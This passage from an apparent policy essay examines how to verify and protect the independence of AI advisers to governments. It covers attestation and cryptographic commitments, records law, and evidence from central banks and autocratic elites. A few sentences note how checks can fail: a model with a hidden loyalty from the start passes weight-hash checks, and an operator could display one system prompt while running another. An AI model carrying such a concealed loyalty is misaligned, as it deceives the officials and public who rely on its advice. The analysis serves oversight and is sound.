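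| Method | What it proves | Reported cost | Whom one must trust | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The approved software and settings were running | About 20% on an H100 | The chip's manufacturer | Commercial services exist |
| Recomputation | The approved configuration gives this answer, allowing for rounding | About one extra run per check | A verifier who has the model and the question | Usable where the law gives full access |
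| Cryptographic proof | The committed model did most of the work | About 1% with random audits; minutes per answer for a small model | No person or company, only the mathematics and the checking software | Research prototypes |

A government with working courts would probably do best to attest every answer and have an outside body recompute the important ones. Cheating would then require defeating the hardware and corrupting the verifier. The prospects are worse under a ruler. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty methods of governing AI systems in use, including attestation. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

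All three methods compare the adviser with an approved configuration, but none can show that the approved configuration was unbiased. If the first system prompt already favoured the government, the log would correctly show that nobody had changed it. A model with a hidden loyalty from the start would also pass, because the hash of its weights would stay the same. Someone still has to test for such loyalties separately.

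### Open prompts and sealed commitments

The simplest way to let people check a system prompt is to publish it. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it without cryptography because xAI let users read the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

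Users would have had trouble proving this from Grok's answers alone, since a chatbot can leave out a source for many innocent reasons. The text of the instruction proved it, but the public had to rely on xAI's account of who had added it and why. A signed log entry with the names of the author and approver would have supported or contradicted Babuschkin's account. Users also had to assume that the prompt they could read was the one in use. A less open company could have displayed a clean prompt and run another, which attestation would expose.

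Much of a cabinet adviser's system prompt could be public too, because instructions about format or the meaning of "very likely" contain no secrets. Other parts might mention an informant or the government's limits in a negotiation. The office can publish a commitment to those parts without their contents, but an ordinary hash won't always hide them. If a forecast is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The standard remedy, which Guo and colleagues also describe, is to add a long random string *r* to the message *m* before hashing it:

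*c* = *H*(*m* ‖ *r*)

The sign ‖ means joining the two together. The office publishes *c* at once and reveals *m* and *r* later, when anyone can check that they match *c*. For example, it could commit to a harvest forecast in June, buy the grain before prices rose and open the commitment in August. The Merkle tree lets the office open that entry and keep the rest closed.

Sealed entries still show when the office changed something. If the office changed the list of sources six times in the week before a cabinet meeting on food, an auditor would have good reason to investigate. A foreign spy could learn from the same pattern, so the office might publish only one root a day and let only the auditor see the times of individual entries.

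The office might also claim to have lost *m* or *r*, and without both, nobody can open the commitment. A court or archive should therefore receive an encrypted copy of each entry when the office makes it, and the law could treat any commitment the office can't open as a breach.

### Whether a president must keep the record

Cryptography can show that someone deleted a record, but only a law can forbid the deletion. In the United States, that law is the Presidential Records Act of 1978. After Richard Nixon resigned, he reached an agreement that would eventually have allowed the destruction of his Oval Office tapes. Congress took control of the tapes and then made the official records of all later presidents public property, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) recounts. The Act requires presidents to document their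 deliberations and decisions and lets them destroy records only in narrow circumstances, though it exempts purely private material.

DiNapoli thinks that the Act may cover a presidential model's training data as well as its questions and answers. Recent guidance for government agencies suggests that much could still fall outside the Act. According to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), using AI "does not, in and of itself" create a federal record, and whether agencies must keep something depends on how they made and used it. FedScoop reports that agencies must keep AI models and code written by or for them, as well as prompts that staff circulate or use for official purposes. They don't have to keep unused query results, or commercial software such as Gemini that they haven't significantly modified.

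The guidance interprets a separate law, the Federal Records Act, which has never applied to the president's records. But if the White House adopted the same exceptions, it could comply and still leave an auditor with very little to examine. If a leader asked the same question five times and kept one answer, the other four would arguably count as unused query results. Without a copy of the commercial model, nobody could recompute the answer he kept.

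The funding condition DiNapoli suggests would require keeping only enough prompts, outputs and logs to satisfy the Presidential Records Act, so it would leave the Act's uncertainty about what counts as a record. Congress could avoid this problem by listing every item the log must cover and requiring the White House to send each day's root to outside witnesses.

Even a complete record would do little to restrain a sitting president, who controls access to the records while in office. The public must wait five years after the president leaves, and up to twelve for some categories. If a president leaves office in January 2029, a harvest forecast from 2027 would become available in January 2034 at the earliest. Even then, current and former presidents can claim executive privilege, which protects some confidential communications within the executive branch. DiNapoli points out that a president's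 deliberations with an AI raise the same issue. One argument for the privilege, that advisers speak more frankly in private, seems weaker for a machine with no career to protect. But a president's questions can reveal much about his plans, so courts might well protect them. Daily roots would reveal none of this, and would let archivists in 2034 check that the log they received was the one from 2027.

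The validity of the Presidential Records Act is now in doubt. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act* that Congress had no power to pass it. The executive branch treats the office's opinions as binding. *Trump White House to Preserve Records Despite DOJ Opinion* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the White House said President Trump would preserve his records anyway. The American Historical Association and American Oversight sued within days, alleging that new White House rules exempted messages on unofficial accounts and let the president keep records for personal use.

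On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act probably constitutional and ordered White House staff, but not the president or vice president, to comply with it (summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*). The order probably covers an aide's record of a question put to an AI system for the president, but it would not cover a question the president typed himself.

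The administration appealed. At the hearing on 16 October, the judges pressed its lawyer hard, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December, and NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) notes that the case could reach the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service sets out several arguments for the Act: the Supreme Court upheld the law on Nixon's tapes in 1977, the Constitution lets Congress make rules for public property, and the Act gives Congress no right to see a sitting president's records. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the 1977 decision wrong. It also argues that Congress may not use its spending power to regulate another branch of government, so DiNapoli's funding condition would probably meet the same objection.

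### Questions asked elsewhere

A leader who dislikes being on record can ask a chatbot on his own phone, and the official log won't show it. Judge Bates's order addresses a similar problem by requiring White House staff to copy an official account when they send official messages by text or on services that delete them, according to DRG News (2026). A law on AI advisers could likewise require anyone who consults another system on government business to forward the question and answer to the log. Compliance would depend largely on their honesty, but gaps in the log can also be evidence. If a cabinet refuses to import grain and the log contains no question about the harvest for the previous two months, a legislature can ask what the cabinet relied on.

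A log also deters only people who would suffer if caught. Shiina and colleagues assume that the company running their system won't cheat in ways its users could detect, because it would lose their trust. An elected leader may have similar reasons for caution, but a ruler who can dismiss the auditor may not care if a consistency proof fails. He could also appoint all the witnesses and have them sign whatever he likes.

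A witness abroad is harder to control and needs only about 117 kilobytes to store ten years of daily roots. If an official later smuggles out the log, or a new government opens it, those roots will show whether anyone rewrote it after the witness received them. Until then, the roots give nobody inside the country the power to act on a failed proof.

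## Legal independence and actual independence in autocracies

A ruler who can ignore a failed consistency proof can also ignore a law. Central banks offer the best evidence on whether laws restrain such rulers. Good Authority's *Can central banks and sound money survive a collapse in the rule of law?* (2025) points out that governments as different as those of Britain, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela have made their central banks legally independent. If these laws lowered inflation even under rulers who could break them, a law protecting an AI adviser might be worth having in an autocracy too.

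### Measuring independence in practice

The simplest measure of a central bank's actual independence is how often its governor changes. A governor who expects to leave before the government does has reason to please it. Most governments face an election every four or five years, so more than about 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year is a warning sign. Argentine law used to give the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average. Low turnover is harder to interpret, because an obedient governor may also stay for decades.

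A simple count also doesn't distinguish retirements from dismissals. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, looked at the motives for 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They set aside those that followed the normal rules without any sign in the press of government displeasure or favouritism. All three then read the news coverage of the rest and excluded departures over personal scandals. That left 50 politically motivated changes, or 38 per cent of the total. The governors who left in these changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 for the others.

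Governments can also pressure a governor without dismissing her. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' reports on each country's economy. For each of 118 central banks, she recorded every quarter whether the analysts mentioned political pressure and, if so, whether the bank was resisting or giving in. Thirty-nine per cent of the banks faced pressure at least once, nearly always for lower interest rates. This measure misses pressure that analysts never hear about. It also can't distinguish a bank whose independence the ruler respects from one so obedient that he never needs to pressure it.

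Economists can also compare what a central bank lends to the government with what the law allows. A government can get around a strict limit by having a state company borrow on its behalf, so the comparison needs to include loans to state companies.

A single bank can do very well in law and badly in practice. Suppose a country's law scores 0.9 for its protection of the governor, 0.8 for policy, 1.0 for objectives and 0.9 for lending limits. With the weights of the legal index described earlier, the total is 0.90 out of 1. The bank's record over ten years might still look like this:

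| | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | Six-year term, dismissal only for misconduct | Five changes in ten years, three of them within a month of a dispute with the president |
| Interest rates | The bank alone decides | Analysts reported political pressure in 24 of 40 quarters |
| Lending to the government | At most 5 per cent of the previous year's tax revenue | 12 per cent, under an emergency clause that parliament renews every year |

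Turkey comes close to this invented example. Binder (2024) reports in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* that Turkey's central bank had an average legal independence score of 0.9 from 2010, higher than about 90 per cent of central banks, but faced pressure in 60 per cent of quarters.

### What happens after a government passes the law

Turkey is not unusual. Binder found almost no relation between a central bank's legal independence score and how often it faced pressure, although in poorer countries banks with higher scores faced slightly less. Bolhuis and colleagues found no relation between these scores and politically motivated changes of governor.

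A stronger law may even lead a government to interfere in another way. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, studied 317 appointments of governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They used biographies, international press coverage and a survey of 262 academic economists to rate how independent each new governor seemed. Appointments did not become more independent as the laws improved. Where the bank had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to shield the governor from politics were followed by more political appointments. Economists use the term "seesaw effect" when a government that loses one means of control makes more use of another. The effect was weaker in countries trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which suggests that outside pressure can limit it.

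A law that makes a central bank independent could lower inflation in two ways. The bank might print less money (discipline), or people might expect lower inflation because they trust the bank (credibility). In *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (2014), Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks used data on 78 countries from 1973 to 2008 to separate these effects, and found that legal independence reduced inflation only in democracies. They argue that an opposition and a free press make it harder for a government to interfere with the bank or change its law without anyone objecting.

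Garriga and Rodriguez (2019), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. They compared each country with itself over time, allowing for its exchange rate policy, political unrest and the previous year's inflation. Their main estimate is

change in ln(inflation) = −(0.552 + 0.057*D*) × change in legal score

where *D* is the country's score on a common scale of democracy, from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Suppose a country with a floating currency raises its legal score from 0.2 to 0.8. In a full democracy, predicted inflation falls from 14.8 to 7.5 per cent. In an autocracy with a *D* of −7, it falls only from 12.6 to 11.5 per cent.

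Even that small fall in inflation may not be real. When Garriga and Rodriguez divided the countries into four groups by regime, they found an effect in three, including the milder autocracies, but no significant effect in the most autocratic group (a *D* of −6 or lower). When they tested each part of the law separately, limits on lending to the government, which make up half of the legal index, were associated with lower inflation only in democracies. A clear legal goal of stable prices was associated with lower inflation in some undemocratic countries too. Limits on what the government may demand therefore seem to need the most support from other institutions.

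In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque used data from 155 countries up to 2023 to measure how much faster the money supply grew than the economy. Large reforms reduced this gap by about 2 to 3 per cent and took around ten years to have their full effect. When they separated the countries by regime, the effect was significant only in democracies.

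Other researchers doubt that central bank law matters much by itself. Daniyar Nurbayev concluded in 2017 that the law has no significant effect on price stability where the rule of law is weak, according to *What is Central Bank Independence?*, a research summary from the American Institute for Economic Research. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) compares 150 countries from 2000 to 2023 and finds that those with more effective governments had lower inflation, even after allowing for their central bank laws. Zimbabwe strengthened its central bank's independence in 1995 and later suffered one of the worst hyperinflations in history.

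### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about where to draw the line between regimes. Jung and colleagues count every country with a democracy score of 5 or lower as an autocracy, so their group mixes absolute rulers with presidents who face a real but weak opposition. Garriga and Rodriguez separate the two and find their effect among the presidents who face opposition. The results are compatible if a law helps a little under a partly restrained leader and not at all under an unrestrained one. An earlier theory by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues predicts something similar. A reform should do little where the leader can easily undermine it or where strong institutions had already prevented bad policy, and do the most good in between.

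In *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset*, Garriga added almost 100 countries that earlier studies had usually left out, and found that the link between legal independence and inflation depends heavily on which countries are included. Inflation figures are also least reliable in autocracies, where they matter most for this question. Argentina's elected government falsified its price index. If an autocrat did the same after passing a central bank law, the law would appear to have lowered inflation.

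Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments often strengthen the central bank after a period of high inflation, which can make independent banks look worse than they are. As with fiscal councils, some of the law's apparent effect may also come from the same government's other reforms, such as budget cuts. Garriga and Rodriguez, like Jung and colleagues, try to solve this problem by using only the part of each country's legal changes that its neighbours' laws can predict. A country tends to reform its central bank when its neighbours do, for reasons that may have little to do with its own inflation.

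This helps, but it can't rule out every other explanation, because neighbours also share trade, lenders and crises. If inflation falls across a whole region for some other reason while reform is spreading, the method will count that fall as an effect of the reforms. Garriga and Rodriguez's basic estimate nearly tripled when they used this method. That may be because the simpler method understated the effect, or because neighbours influenced inflation directly. The difference between democracies and autocracies was also no longer statistically significant. The finding of no effect in the harshest autocracies is also uncertain because noisy data could hide a small effect.

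There is better evidence that interference does damage. Bolhuis and colleagues tracked economies month by month after governments announced a politically motivated change of governor, and compared them with similar economies that had no such change. Interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. Long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point more than in the comparison group, but only when the new governor held unorthodox views. A government that dismisses a governor may have been planning looser policy anyway, though the researchers found that expected budget changes did not explain their results. Binder found that inflation tended to rise after political pressure even when the bank resisted, perhaps because people doubted that it would keep resisting. Ministers could similarly lose trust in an AI adviser if they learned that the leader's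 office had tried and failed to change one of its forecasts.

### Turkey and Russia

In 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan deleted by decree the clause that gave Turkey's central bank governor a five-year term. The following July he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had refused to lower interest rates. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, lasted 16 months. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, lost his job after less than five months, in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its main rate from 17 to 19 per cent. Inflation averaged 14 per cent in 2017–18 and 63 per cent in 2022–23, according to EconoFact. These are official figures, from a statistics agency whose head Erdoğan had also dismissed. The pandemic and higher energy prices account for some of the rise, but few other countries saw a comparable one.

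After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan changed course and appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan as governor. She raised the main rate from 8.5 to 45 per cent in eight months. She resigned in February 2024, after a newspaper reported that her father had been interfering at the bank, which the bank denied. Her deputy took over and raised the rate again. Bolhuis and colleagues don't count her departure as political, but Turkey had still changed its governor five times in less than five years. The sharp rise in rates shows that Erdoğan had started to allow orthodox policy, but he could still stop it, because no new law prevented him from dismissing Erkan as he had dismissed Ağbal.

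Russia looks like the opposite case. Elvira Nabiullina has run its central bank since June 2013. She raised the main interest rate to 20 per cent days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and to 21 per cent in October 2024, while the heads of large state companies complained in public. In November 2026 she said the rate would fall during 2027 but stay in double digits, according to the Russian business site rb.ru. Her bank would rank among the most independent in the world if independence were measured only by how rarely the governor changes.

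But she has visibly defied only industrialists and ministers. President Vladimir Putin needs a stable currency and working banks to pay for the war, and her policy has helped provide both. There is no public case of her prevailing over Putin on something he strongly wanted. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that she had tried to resign after the invasion and that he had refused to let her go. An expert whom ministers cannot overrule, but who cannot leave without the president's permission, has his protection rather than independence.

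Nabiullina's third term ends in June 2027, and the law doesn't allow her a fourth, the newspaper *Vechernyaya Kazan* reported in June 2026. According to the Russian news site BFM.ru, Andrei Kostin, head of the state-controlled bank VTB, has since proposed making her governor for life. Anatoly Aksakov, chair of the financial markets committee in the lower house of parliament, suggested reconsidering the three-term limit, and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, backed an extension on 7 December, the site also reported. The Kremlin's spokesman declined to comment on the idea the same day, but told reporters that decision-makers always consider the opinion of business, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti.

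Extending the governor's time in office beyond the legal limit would probably make her less independent, even though it would look like a vote of confidence. A governor in her last permitted term has no reappointment to lose, but if she hopes for a special change in the law, she has to stay in favour with the people who could pass it. Passing it would also show how easily they can rewrite the rules about her job.

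Erdoğan and Putin both tolerated competent central bankers when they found them useful. Suppose a good expert brings a ruler 10 units of benefit a year, and her unwelcome decisions do him 3 units of harm in an ordinary year and 15 in a crisis or before an election. He will leave her alone in every ordinary year, and outsiders may mistake this for independence. They can find out whether anything besides his own interest protects her only in a year when she does him more harm than good. Erdoğan believed that high interest rates caused inflation, so he saw orthodox governors as harmful almost from the start. Putin may never have had a year in which Nabiullina did him more harm than good.

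### Why a ruler would pass such a law

One reason autocrats pass laws making their central banks independent is to attract foreign money. Bodea and Hicks note that countries with more independent central banks attract more foreign investment and get better credit ratings. If a ruler owes foreign lenders $10 billion at 9 per cent interest, and a new central bank law persuades them to accept 8 per cent, he saves $100 million a year for as long as they believe the law will be followed. The IMF has often asked for such laws in return for its loans, and governments also copy their neighbours.

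Domestic politics can matter too. Garriga and Rodriguez mention research suggesting that the law may be part of a deal between powerful members of the regime, none of whom wants another to control the money supply. If so, they have a reason to defend it. A ruler may also pass such a law to restrict whoever comes next, in which case it does little to restrain the ruler who passes it. General Augusto Pinochet's government made Chile's central bank independent in 1989, after he had lost a referendum on staying in power and a few months before an elected president took office.

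The reason for a law making the central bank independent affects how long a ruler will respect it. A ruler who wants cheap loans will respect it while he needs them and lenders can see what he is doing. But he may rarely need to repeal the law to control the bank. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence*, which combines a model of bargaining with data from more than 9,000 analyst reports, predicts that populist leaders will often get a legally independent bank to do what they want without changing its law.

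An AI adviser would make this easier because investors can't see its system prompt. They can see a central bank's interest rate and read about a dismissal within minutes, so a ruler who interferes with the bank faces at least some consequences. A ruler could pass a good law on the independence of his AI adviser, win praise and perhaps investment for it, and alter the adviser's forecasts the same week. A ruler about to leave office might also want to protect an adviser he had already tuned to his own opinions, so that his successor would have to keep it.

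### Signs that an AI adviser is independent in practice

An index of AI adviser laws would probably reveal little about actual independence in autocracies, like the index of central bank laws. Observers would need to measure what happens to the adviser after the law passes. The signs below are proposals adapted from the measures for central banks, and nobody appears to have tested them.

| Measure for central banks | Proposed sign for an AI adviser | What could mislead an observer |
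|---|---|---|
| Turnover of governors | Configuration changes with no published reason or test results | Security repairs that staff can't explain at once |
| Dismissals after a political dispute | Unexplained changes shortly before decisions that matter to the leader | A few changes may cluster by chance |
| Reports of political pressure | Logged requests to revise an answer, and the share that succeeded | Staff who soften the answer before anyone asks |
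| Political appointments | Ties between the leader and the head of the office that runs the adviser | A loyal past doesn't always mean loyal conduct |
| Lending beyond the legal limit | Use of data or instructions that the approved configuration doesn't allow | Exceptions that the law itself permits |
| A governor who defies the ruler and keeps her job | Advice that contradicted the leader, reached ministers unchanged and cost the adviser nothing afterwards | The disagreement may have been about something he didn't care about |

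The timing of changes to an adviser's configuration can reveal more than their number. Suppose an office makes 40 changes in a year and gives no reason for four of them. The missing reasons may be due to carelessness. But if three of those four changes were made in the two weeks before cabinet meetings on food, and these periods make up only a tenth of the year, somebody should ask what the three changes did. The chance of at least three falling in those periods at random would be about 0.4 per cent.

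Evidence that an adviser has contradicted its leader needs the most careful interpretation. Suppose an observer thinks an adviser is equally likely to be protected or merely tolerated. A protected adviser would remain unaltered after every disagreement, while a tolerated one would remain unaltered after 90 per cent of minor disagreements and 20 per cent of serious ones. If the adviser is unaltered after ten minor disagreements, the probability that it is protected rises from 50 to 74 per cent. If it is unaltered after a single serious one, the probability rises from 50 to 83 per cent. In the wheat example, forecasting a failed harvest is a serious test because of the leader's promise. Correcting him fifty times on the population of foreign cities would be very little evidence that the adviser was protected.

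Observers should keep watching after the disagreement, because a leader may leave the adviser unaltered and simply stop using it. Over the next six months, they could check whether the adviser still has its data sources and its place on the cabinet's agenda, and whether ministers still ask it the same kinds of questions. If questions about food fell from 20 a month to two after the harvest forecast, the adviser lost its influence even though its configuration stayed the same. If an adviser has never contradicted the leader, either the leader has always been right or someone has made sure that the adviser agrees with him.

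The seesaw effect is a reason to collect all of these signs together. If a law protects the weights and the system prompt, a ruler will probably try to control whatever the law leaves open, such as the choice of sources or the head of the office. Fewer unexplained configuration changes would then be good news only if the ruler had not appointed an ally, such as his former campaign manager, to head the office.

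Binder could measure pressure on 118 central banks because analysts write about all of them for paying clients, and Bolhuis and colleagues could read about every dismissal in the newspapers. If an AI adviser works in secret, outsiders have no similar reports to count. Anyone who compiles these signs should therefore give a government that withholds the information a low score rather than none, so that a ruler can't avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.

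## Elite coalitions as enforcers

A poor transparency score hurts a ruler only if he needs something from the people who read it. The generals, police chiefs and party bosses around him can do him more harm because they control troops, money and offices. Political scientists call these people the elite, and some of them have removed rulers without going to court. A country has a collective leadership when a small group rules and its members can restrain or remove their leader. In an autocracy, the elite may be the only people inside the country who can enforce an AI adviser's independence.

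### A credible threat and a view of the accounts

In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) ask why some dictators accept institutions that may restrain them. In their model, a dictator needs allies to govern and promises them a share of the benefits. No court can hold him to the promise, and because he works in secret, his allies can't easily tell whether he has broken it.

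Suppose a ruler promises the elites who support him half of the state's income, which is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. If he hands over 20 and blames a bad year, they can't tell whether he is honest or has kept 80. If they never rebel, he can claim that every year is bad. If they rebel whenever they receive only 20, they will sometimes fight an honest ruler, which badly hurts both sides. A party committee or advisory council that shows them the accounts lets them rebel only when he cheats. The ruler benefits too, because he no longer risks a revolt every time income falls.

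The accounts are of little use to allies who are too weak to act on them. Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing institutions work only when allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and fail once the ruler becomes too strong for anyone to believe the threat.

An invented example shows what makes the threat credible. A ruler has altered the AI adviser's forecasts, which costs his colleagues 10 units in bad decisions and lost influence. Acting against him costs them 3 whether or not they succeed. If they succeed, with probability *p*, they recover the 10. Acting therefore pays only if

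10*p* − 3 > 0

which means that *p* must exceed 0.3.

Now suppose the ruler has four colleagues and cannot survive if three of them oppose him. A colleague who acts needs at least two of the other three to join in. If each of them does so with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

*p* = 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

When *q* is 0.3, *p* is 0.22, so acting is a mistake. When *q* is 0.9, *p* is 0.97. The break-even point is a *q* of about 0.36.

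In the wheat example, suppose the ruler's office has sent the four ministers a reassuring version of the forecast, and each has privately obtained the original. Each would act if he thought the others had seen it too, but he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that any given colleague has. Nobody acts, although all four know the truth. Telling each minister in private that the others have seen the original may not be enough, because he would still wonder whether they know that he has seen it, and a colleague who thinks he is alone will keep quiet.

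Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Reading the original aloud with all four in the room would quickly make its contents common knowledge. This would make action possible but would not guarantee it. If each still expects the others to stay silent, *q* is zero and all four will stay silent.

A ruler can also avoid resistance by taking a little at a time. If *p* is 0.6, a violation that takes 10 from his colleagues is worth resisting, but one that takes 4 is not, because they would give up 3 to recover 2.4 on average. After three of these smaller violations, they have lost 12. If he has meanwhile replaced two generals, *p* may have fallen below 0.3, the threshold for resisting a loss of 10. Fear of punishment also raises that threshold. If the ruler imprisons colleagues who fail, and they lose another 30, resisting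 is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 0.83.

### Institutions that strengthen a rival

Most dictatorships have bodies in which the elite could hold the ruler to account. According to the political scientist Anne Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship*, autocrats had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time between 1946 and 2008, and a legislature 85 per cent of the time. Yet 44 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies over the same years were not peaceful. Meng argues that an institution restrains a ruler only if it shifts power to other people. A vice president or defence minister has money, staff and followers, and the rest of the elite can see whom to rally behind. A ruler who creates such a post, in Meng's account, gives someone else power that can be used against her.

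Meng opens by comparing Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania also had a cabinet that shared power, and its constitution came to include term limits and a named successor. The regime has survived four changes of president. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled without a prime minister or a defence minister for more than half of his time in power, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party and dissolved the assembly. Two countries can't prove the argument, since a ruler who accepts limits may differ in other ways from one who refuses them, but they do show that we can learn little from the mere existence of a party or a legislature.

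Meng's *Accessing the State* uses a model to explain why a ruler would strengthen his own rivals. In the model, a ruler and the elite divide a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. Suppose that a revolt would destroy a tenth of the benefit and would succeed now with probability 0.85. In the next period, the probability of success could be anything from 0 to 0.9, or 0.45 on average. Rebelling now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 1.53, to the elite. Staying loyal is worth at most 1 now and 0.9 × 0.45 later, a total of about 1.41. The elite would therefore do better to rebel even if the ruler gave them all of today's benefit.

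A weak ruler can keep the elite loyal by appointing a powerful deputy, so that the probability of a successful revolt in the next period can't fall below 0.28. The average probability then rises to 0.59 and the elite's expected payoff in that period to about 0.53, which is enough to make loyalty worth as much as revolt. The appointment lets the ruler survive the current period but weakens him in later ones. A ruler who starts out strong doesn't need to make it.

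If that is right, the elite should demand a shared AI adviser soon after a coup or a disputed succession, when a new ruler has to make concessions. But by Meng's test, sharing the adviser would restrain the ruler only if the people who received its forecasts already had some power.

### The Chilean junta

In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros (2002) disputes the usual description of General Augusto Pinochet's Chile as one-man rule. He relies largely on verbatim transcripts of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him.

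After Chile's coup of September 1973, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police formed a junta. The armed forces had always been separate services, and none could give the others orders. In 1974 and 1975 the commanders agreed that Pinochet, who led the army, would be president, but that the junta would make the laws by unanimous vote. Any commander could therefore block a law that enlarged Pinochet's powers. When Pinochet later tried to take over lawmaking as well, the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and they settled the dispute with a compromise, the constitution of 1980.

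The unanimity rule protected the commanders only from one another. Barros found that when they agreed, no institution limited them, and the courts did not protect the victims of their repression. The rule also didn't always keep a commander in his job. In July 1978 Pinochet and the two other commanders forced out Gustavo Leigh of the air force, who had pressed for a faster return to civilian rule.

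The constitution gave Pinochet eight more years, followed by a plebiscite in 1988 on whether he should have another eight. It also created a Constitutional Tribunal of seven judges, who had to approve the most important laws before they took effect. *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It* (Verdugo, 2021) explains that the regime controlled every appointment and expected approval. The Tribunal usually sided with the regime, and even banned political organisations for it. But in September 1985 it ruled that an electoral court must supervise the plebiscite, although the text of the constitution supported the junta's plan to set up that court afterwards. The junta gave way, and two months later it published the law on the electoral court, the *Ley Orgánica Constitucional sobre el Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones* (1985). Further rulings up to April 1988 made it harder for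 officials to strike voters off the register and easier to fund parties, and obliged the junta to name the date of the vote.

Verdugo gives two reasons for the regime's obedience. Defying the Tribunal would have split Pinochet's supporters, many of whom believed in the promised return to civilian rule, and would have discredited the constitution that was supposed to protect the military afterwards. Pinochet also expected to win, so fair rules seemed to carry little risk. For example, if staying in office was worth 100 to him, a split might have meant a loss of 20. If he thought fair rules reduced his chance of winning by 5 percentage points, obeying meant an expected loss of only 5. Had he thought they reduced it by 50 points, the expected loss would have been 50, and defiance would have been the better choice.

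Pinochet preferred official polls that predicted victory to a June 1988 poll that had him behind, 41 per cent to 37. An honest adviser who reported only to him might therefore have harmed Chile by warning him in time to overrule the judges. Verdugo also thinks that Barros goes too far in comparing the regime to constitutional government. The regime later declined to renew the term of Eugenio Valenzuela, the judge who wrote the 1985 ruling.

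On the night of the plebiscite, 5 October 1988, the government announced that Pinochet was ahead and then stopped releasing hourly results, according to Kornbluh's *Oscars* (2013), a commentary on declassified US documents. One of these, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, reports that the government also cut the other junta members off from the official figures, which came over the army's network, so they had to follow the opposition's count. Fernando Matthei, Leigh's successor at the air force, and Rodolfo Stange, the police commander, had already discussed what to do if Pinochet tried to overturn a defeat, but neither had raised it with the navy's José Merino.

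When Matthei arrived at the presidential palace for a meeting at about one in the morning, he told reporters that Pinochet appeared to have lost. Inside, Pinochet asked the junta to sign a document giving him extraordinary powers and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei, Stange and even the army's own representative refused, and Pinochet accepted defeat by 54.7 per cent to 43.

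The commanders probably all knew the result before Matthei spoke, but afterward each also knew that the others knew, and that one of them had publicly committed himself. In terms of the illustration above, his remark raised *q*.

The US report includes a warning that it had not been fully evaluated, and part of it seems to come from Matthei himself, who had reason to exaggerate his own role. The US government had also warned the junta and Pinochet not to cancel the vote, and a CIA informant said that the police had refused an order that would have let rival crowds clash in the streets. These pressures may have mattered as much as Matthei did. Defeat was also bearable for Pinochet. The constitution let him stay president for another year and five months, as Barros notes in the chapter *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*, and he commanded the army until 1998.

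### Moscow after Stalin, Beijing before and under Xi

Soviet leaders after Stalin had no tradition of independent armed services, but several of them each ran a bureaucracy that reported to them first. In June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, they arrested Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security police. To arrange the arrest, Nikita Khrushchev had to sound out the others one at a time, because Beria's men guarded their offices and could listen to their telephones.

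In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, voted to remove Khrushchev. He replied that only the much larger Central Committee could do so. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, sent military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, and they kept Khrushchev in office. The seven had a majority on the Presidium, but they couldn't enforce their decision because they didn't control the aircraft.

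The plotters of October 1964 prepared better. They canvassed the Central Committee for months and recruited the head of the KGB, so the agency that should have warned Khrushchev didn't. A former bodyguard passed on a warning through Khrushchev's son, but Khrushchev went on holiday anyway. His colleagues called him back and dismissed him. They also resolved that nobody should again lead both the party and the government, which preserved two rival staffs.

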